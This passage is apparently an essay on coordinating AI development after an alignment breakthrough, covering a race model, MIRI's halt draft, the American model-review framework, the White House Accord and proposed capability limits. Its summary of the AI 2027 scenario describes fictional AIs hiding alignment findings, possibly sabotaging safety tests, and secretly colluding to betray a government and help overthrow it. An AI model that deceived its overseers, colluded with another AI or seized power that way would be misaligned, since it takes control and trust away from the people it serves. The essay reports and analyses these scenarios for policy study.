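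Suppose you value a world order led by your country at 1, a shared one at 0.7, one led by your rival at 0.4, and extinction at 0. These values are invented, and your rival sees the situation the same way from its own side. If both countries wait, they have a 0.9 chance of avoiding extinction and sharing the world order, so your expected value is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If both rush, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.5 if you win and 0.4 if your rival wins. Your expected value is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.33.

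Now suppose that alignment research succeeds and both countries use the results, so the three risks fall to 5%, 6% and 1%.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your expected value before | Your expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Waits | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Rush | Waits | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Wait | Rushes | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Rush | Rushes | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Before the breakthrough, the game is a stag hunt, so an agreement to wait can hold. The breakthrough turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both would still be better off if both waited (0.69) than if both rushed (0.66).

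The world is nevertheless safer. The risk of extinction in a race falls from 55% to 5.5%, which is lower than the 10% they faced before the breakthrough if both countries waited. But because their agreement no longer holds, they miss the chance to reduce the risk to 1%.

A smaller success could be much worse. If research reduces all three risks by the same proportion, the agreement stops being stable once they have fallen by about 30%. A country's own superintelligence then carries a risk of about 35%, and a race about 38%. Two countries that had been waiting under an agreement with a 10% risk would have a reason to start a race almost four times as dangerous. Research would have to reduce the risks by more than 80% to make the race as safe as their original agreement.

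These results depend heavily on how much each country values a shared order. If *s* is that value, *p* the risk from your own superintelligence and *n* the risk if neither country rushes, waiting is your best response to a rival that waits when

*s* × (1 − *n*) > 1 − *p*.

Before the breakthrough, a country would want to wait only if *s* is above about 0.56. Afterwards the threshold rises to 0.96, so the country would have to value sharing power almost as much as holding it alone. If *s* is below about 0.67 after the breakthrough, both countries prefer the race, and a mediator has no dilemma to solve.

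The example also assumes that when both countries rush, only the winner's AI can cause extinction. Carlsmith notes that two projects may add to each other's risk. If both systems must be safe and their failures are independent, rushing against a rival that rushes is worth only 0.14 before the breakthrough, less than the 0.16 from waiting. Waiting is then the best choice whatever the rival does. After the breakthrough, rushing is again better in both cases, so the breakthrough weakens restraint even more under this assumption.

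Better forecasts could lead countries either to wait or to rush. With the original risks, a country that believes its own superintelligence carries a risk below 37% will rush even if its rival waits. If a country believes the risk is 20% and AI forecasters convince it that the true figure is 50%, it has a reason to wait. A correction from 50% to 20% would remove that reason.

AI negotiators and inspectors could still save the agreement after the breakthrough. Suppose a country that secretly starts to rush gets caught with probability *d*, early enough for its rival to join the race on equal terms. Cheating then yields 0.95 if it goes unnoticed and 0.66 if it is caught. It stops being worthwhile once *d* exceeds about 90%, a rate that inspectors looking for secret research would struggle to reach. But if negotiators find a better deal that raises the value of the shared order from 0.7 to 0.8,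 a 55% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Negotiation and verification are therefore worth more together than either is alone, and both matter more after alignment succeeds than before.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, one developer aligns its AI but its main rival does not. The fictional American company OpenBrain learns in autumn 2027 that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been hiding alignment discoveries. China's leading project, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. By January 2028, OpenBrain's researchers and their AIs have used Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor.

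OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and in December diplomats from the two countries discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. The countries could verify an agreement by spying, by switching off AI chips, by fitting the chips with tamper-resistant monitors, or with AI lie detectors. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the lie detectors wouldn't help much, because China would not trust American ones and a misaligned Chinese AI might have sabotaged China's own. The engineers find monitored chips more promising, but neither government wants to appear to give in or fully trusts the technology, and the talks achieve nothing.

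In February OpenBrain's newest model presents the President with several strategies, including a compromise with China. The President chooses to race. The two-country example predicts this choice for a leader who has an aligned AI and thinks winning is possible, although in the story the President also fears that China will race regardless.

DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method expected to reduce performance only slightly, and the method fails. In June, American diplomats offer tests designed by Safer-4, which is by now a superintelligence. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent's new system, DeepCent-2, passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the conversation ends there. The Americans have an aligned AI, superhuman advice and a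 way to test the rival system, but the two governments still can't agree on whether DeepCent-2 is safe.

The AIs then negotiate a deal themselves. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. They write a treaty that both governments like and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their private bargain. Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AI that complies with the treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but the Chinese leaders hear only the cover story, and in 2030 the AIs help to overthrow them.

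The story needs much more than the alignment breakthrough to get from one aligned AI to a safe world. OpenBrain can slow down without losing its lead because the President uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of its five closest American competitors and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and leaves it with only one serious rival. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. A company in that position would probably lose its lead for good if it spent three months on alignment.

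The misaligned AI also has to prefer a bargain to a fight. DeepCent-2 knows it is weaker, wants resources that the two AIs can divide, and hardly cares what happens on Earth. If it had a 10% chance of winning a war and valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it should accept any secure share above 10%. An AI that placed no value on a partial share, or overestimated its chances of winning, would have no reason to make the offer.

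Enforcement also requires the favourable assumption that Consensus-1 works as intended, even though a deceptive AI helped to design it. The two AIs don't need to find every old chip, because the new chips will soon control most of the military and economic power in both countries. This works against an army, but a hidden group with a few old chips might still be able to build a biological weapon. The treaty is therefore enough only if defences against such weapons are also good enough.

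People have to trust Safer-4 without being able to check its work. AIs wrote most of its safety case and most of the tests it passed, and the alignment team knows it won't get a second chance if it has made a mistake. The Chinese government trusts its AI in much the same way and loses its country. A real government that considered this possibility would have good reason to keep AI out of its negotiations, which would remove much of the help that Christiano and Carlsmith hope for.

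The scenario does not recommend this path, and it acknowledges making optimistic assumptions about alignment. It draws partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, but it describes only what could happen and gives no probability that it will. *AI 2040*, by the same team, recommends a long slowdown that would give human negotiators far more time than they have in this scenario.

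## Agreeing limits before alignment research has succeeded

In most of the plans so far, a developer solves alignment first and then has to deal with everyone else. Governments and developers could instead agree first to stay below a dangerous level of capability, and researchers would use the extra time to learn how to go further safely. This approach avoids the objection that research plans put off coordination, but developers would have to hold back before anyone could offer them a safe way to continue.

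### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI spent two decades on technical work before it came to favour agreeing limits first. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

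At the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) explained that until recently its staff had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, which had obvious difficulties. They changed their minds because they had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than the staff had expected. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan they knew of looked worse.

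MIRI's new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from "malicious or incautious actors". A research breakthrough might meet the first condition, but it wouldn't meet the second as long as there were holdouts. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment needed to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

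Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote, writing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term, especially technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. Over the next one to three years, Thiergart expected more from persuading decision-makers at the laboratories than from regulation. A reader thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to it. The reader argued that progress might come suddenly, as it did in physics when Einstein dropped the assumption behind a decades-long search for the ether.

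Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research then appeared to make progress. One reply conceded that the argument for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. This concedes too much, because if automated research succeeds, the discoverer no longer needs a halt to gain time, but governments still need some way to restrain developers who ignore the discovery.

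### The draft agreement of November 2025

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI propose a design for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would try to bring in every other country. It would limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

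| Size of training run | Rule | Time 16 H100 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than four years |

The last column assumes that each H100, a common chip for training AI, can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half that speed. Under the draft, anyone who wanted to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Someone cheating with a legal number of unmonitored chips could therefore secretly train a small model but would need years to reach the upper limit.

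The limit is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computing power as the agreement would allow. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. But the limit weakens with time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, then after 16 months a permitted run could match one that used four times as much computing power at the start of the halt. After ten years, it could match one that used about 33,000 times as much. So the coalition would also have to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and it could change the thresholds.

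To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how all of them are used. Inspectors could find hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. At first, they would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, mainly to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of this in-person monitoring. The coalition would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research ban, and these are much weaker tools. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or the coalition's technical staff.

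The penalties apply to countries that refuse to join as well as to members that cheat. They start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions and visa bans. If these don't work, the coalition would disrupt the dangerous project. This might well stop a small country, but it is less clear how it would stop China or the United States, the two countries that run the agreement. If either threw out the inspectors, the other would have to choose between attacking its rival's data centres and resuming the race. Carlsmith mentions that countries could make the threat of attack more credible by building their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack.

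The drafters want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. That rules out the most ambitious form of automated alignment research, because a system that can take over alignment research can probably take over capabilities research too. A more modest form could continue. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents trained small models for about half an hour on one chip. On the table's assumptions, that takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the lower threshold. The agreement would preserve access to safe current applications, so researchers might be able to keep using such agents, but they could not train much more capable replacements. The ban on research would also apply if an alignment experiment produced a better way to train frontier models.

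Solving alignment quickly would also not remove several of the dangers the drafters list. Rapid automation could destabilise economies. AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give a country a reason to strike first, help criminals or terrorists make biological weapons, or let a government watch and suppress its whole population. All of this could happen with AI that obeys its owner perfectly. The drafters hope that people who don't worry about misalignment will support a halt for these reasons.

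This agreement would do more about holdouts than any other measure discussed here. It would stop them from building systems that need an alignment method, rather than make them adopt one, since there may not be one when the agreement begins. If researchers later found a method, the coalition could allow larger training runs only to developers who used it. The inspectors would already be in place, and the countries would have agreed to limits before any of them had a breakthrough to exploit.

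The drafters believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they acknowledged that governments were unwilling to sign it and that advances in AI could make it less effective. AI has since taken over a growing share of AI research, so a halt signed at the end of 2026 would begin much closer to the system it is meant to prevent. Political support would also have to grow a great deal. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human that began demanding an international slowdown in 2026, but neither of the two governments whose support is necessary has adopted that demand.

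### One developer's lead and everyone's limit

A developer can spend its lead on safety without anyone else's permission, which is the main advantage of this approach over a collective limit. Carlsmith adds that it also creates less need for a powerful authority, because nobody has to force anyone else to stop. But how long the developer can wait depends on how quickly its competitors would catch up. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

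Even a short delay could be useful to a company with automated researchers. OpenAI's agents and human researchers together now do about four times the work of the humans alone. If quantity of work were all that mattered, a company working at that rate would do two years' worth of human research in six months, and twenty years' worth during a five-year collective halt. The halt would help even more with experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones.

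When a single developer has used up its lead by holding back alone, it may have an aligned system, but its competitors have caught up and may not have one. The developer must still persuade or stop them. A collective limit applies to competitors during the whole period, provided they have joined or the members can enforce it. In Gan's model, too, one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk far less than a common rule does.

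Individual restraint can still help bring about an agreement. If each side is willing to hold back if the others do, a developer that visibly gives up some of its lead makes its own promise to hold back more believable. If every side assumes the others will cheat, they may all cheat because of that assumption.

### What a halt costs and who controls it

A halt delays the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reduce other threats to humanity. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than those amounts.

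The choice between them can double the length of the halt. Suppose, for example, that the risk starts at 20% and research removes a quarter of what is left each year. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.75, and so on. The halt should last seven years if only the lives of people alive now count, and fourteen if only humanity's survival counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people now alive, assumes a much higher yearly death rate of 2.5%, which would end the halt in this example after three years.

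For this reason Carlsmith objects to advocates who would keep a halt in place until somebody can prove that AI is safe. In the example, the remaining risk is below 0.4% after fourteen years, and further delay does more harm than good even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The calculation also shows why a halt is less worthwhile without alignment research. If the risk doesn't fall, each year of delay still does harm, and the only benefit is the chance to prepare in other ways.

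Allowing alignment research under such limits is hard, though. Researchers need capable models to study and a lot of computing power for automated researchers, and what they learn may help somebody build a more capable system. Any results they share with an international regulator may reach secret projects. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid much of this by using a halt to make human researchers more intelligent and having them solve alignment. They doubt that today's researchers are intelligent enough. They also think regulators would find it easier to judge whether such enhancement had worked than whether a new AI was safe.

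Carlsmith replies that a halt probably can't last long enough for this. Researchers would have to develop the biological enhancement, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work, which he expects to take more than a decade. Running copies of human brains on computers would avoid the slowness of biology, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and he thinks they are still far from succeeding. He thinks automated alignment research is more promising in the few years that a halt might last, so he wants the rules to allow it from the beginning. Because he doesn't expect a single pause to solve alignment for good, he would repeat the process at each new level of capability, with developers showing that they meet a safety standard before going further.

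He worries most about concentrated power. Within a country, a regulator can stop a project without owning the technology, just as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. No such neutral authority exists between countries, so rival governments might merge their AI projects, or a single country might use its AI to gain military dominance and impose the halt on everyone else. Either way, a measure meant to prevent a dangerous AI project would leave one group in control of the world's most powerful AI project.

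Carlsmith answers that an unregulated race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins it. A halt could give countries time to strengthen their checks on companies and governments. They could divide oversight among several independent bodies, publish what those bodies do and set an expiry date for their powers. These safeguards would help against ordinary abuse, but an expiry date is harder to reconcile with the purpose of a halt, since holdouts could wait for it.

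Another objection is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. An agreement could in principle freeze every country at its current level, but the lead of a country ahead in algorithms would shrink if others kept learning in secret or obtained its methods through inspections. Democracies would lose their lead faster if they regulated only themselves. Carlsmith thinks some AI safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss this objection, either because they consider extinction so much worse than permanent dictatorship or because they doubt that anybody could control superintelligence. MIRI's drafters admit that their agreement gives up the American lead and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would.

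This objection is weaker before anyone has solved alignment, because a country that can't control superintelligence gains little by building it before China does. As in the two-country example, a country that waits gives up more after a breakthrough than before one.

Carlsmith still thinks there is a case for restraint despite these problems. He supports building the ability to stop even if governments don't yet use it, and he points out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War against a threat smaller than extinction. But he rejects the view that people worried about AI should work only on a ban. A ban may never come, or may last only three years, and in either case alignment research could decide the outcome.

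### The American review of new models

The United States has come closest to being able to stop a developer. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test their models for national security risks before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

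Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October described the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies can evidently refuse a voluntary request, but the government has shown that it might then use export controls.

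The framework's details are secret. Officials met the leading companies on 4 August to settle it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing in early November. A developer can't easily build its systems to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers test for alignment.

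The framework could keep an American holdout from releasing a dangerous model. It isn't designed to stop the company from training that model or using it internally, where an automated researcher may do the most harm. It also doesn't appear to require any particular alignment method, though officials who can delay a release could ask for one. It gives officials no direct power over a Chinese or French developer.

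### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

In an analysis of the accord, Gan describes four layers of control that each company promises. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and an internal team makes sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee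 AI safety.

The accord is in force only in that the companies have signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and leaves open whether some of it should become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

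The accord includes xAI, the company most conspicuously absent from the employees' letter that summer. Outside auditors could reveal that a signatory isn't using a method it claims to use, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. Signatories can also choose their own alignment methods and build AI as fast as they like. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral haven't signed it.

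Competition law may also limit what the companies can add to it. Gan notes that even their meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow their research would probably raise more, though Gan argues that the law should treat it differently from an agreement on prices. Because of these concerns, American companies may need their government's help to agree on limits.

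MIRI's draft can't take effect without both the US and China, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in including China. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with President Xi.

### Capability limits and how to measure them

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a limit on development itself in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen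 as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve alignment in four years, and the limits it now proposes would still apply after alignment is solved.

A limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training and before any further training. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 in this case. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company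 stands.

Perplexity has an advantage over the computing limit in MIRI's draft. A developer with a better algorithm can train a more capable model without using more computing power, but the model's better predictions will lower its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

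Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay below the limit and still make its model far more capable at that stage, and a binding limit would encourage it to do so.

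Other measurements could make it harder for a developer to keep its loss constant while secretly handing its research over to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

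If every developer accepted and obeyed these limits, holdouts would have to stop at each one until they could show adequate safeguards, and using a proven alignment method would be an obvious way to do that. This is very close to the repeated approval that Carlsmith recommends. But as Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each laboratory would individually promise not to cross the limits. The idea is a proposal that has received a constructive reply, and it includes no body to check the promises or stop a developer that never makes one. Several companies have already weakened earlier promises to pause.

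### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On the day OpenAI published its essay, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

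The G20 includes the United States, China and France, so the compact could reach the governments of nearly all the developers mentioned here as possible holdouts. As announced, though, it sets no capability limit, so a country could honour all four aims while its companies trained ever more powerful systems. The negotiators could still strengthen it, for example by turning independent checks into a duty to show that a new system meets an alignment standard before its developer goes further. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain is not planning to set the example with its own law.
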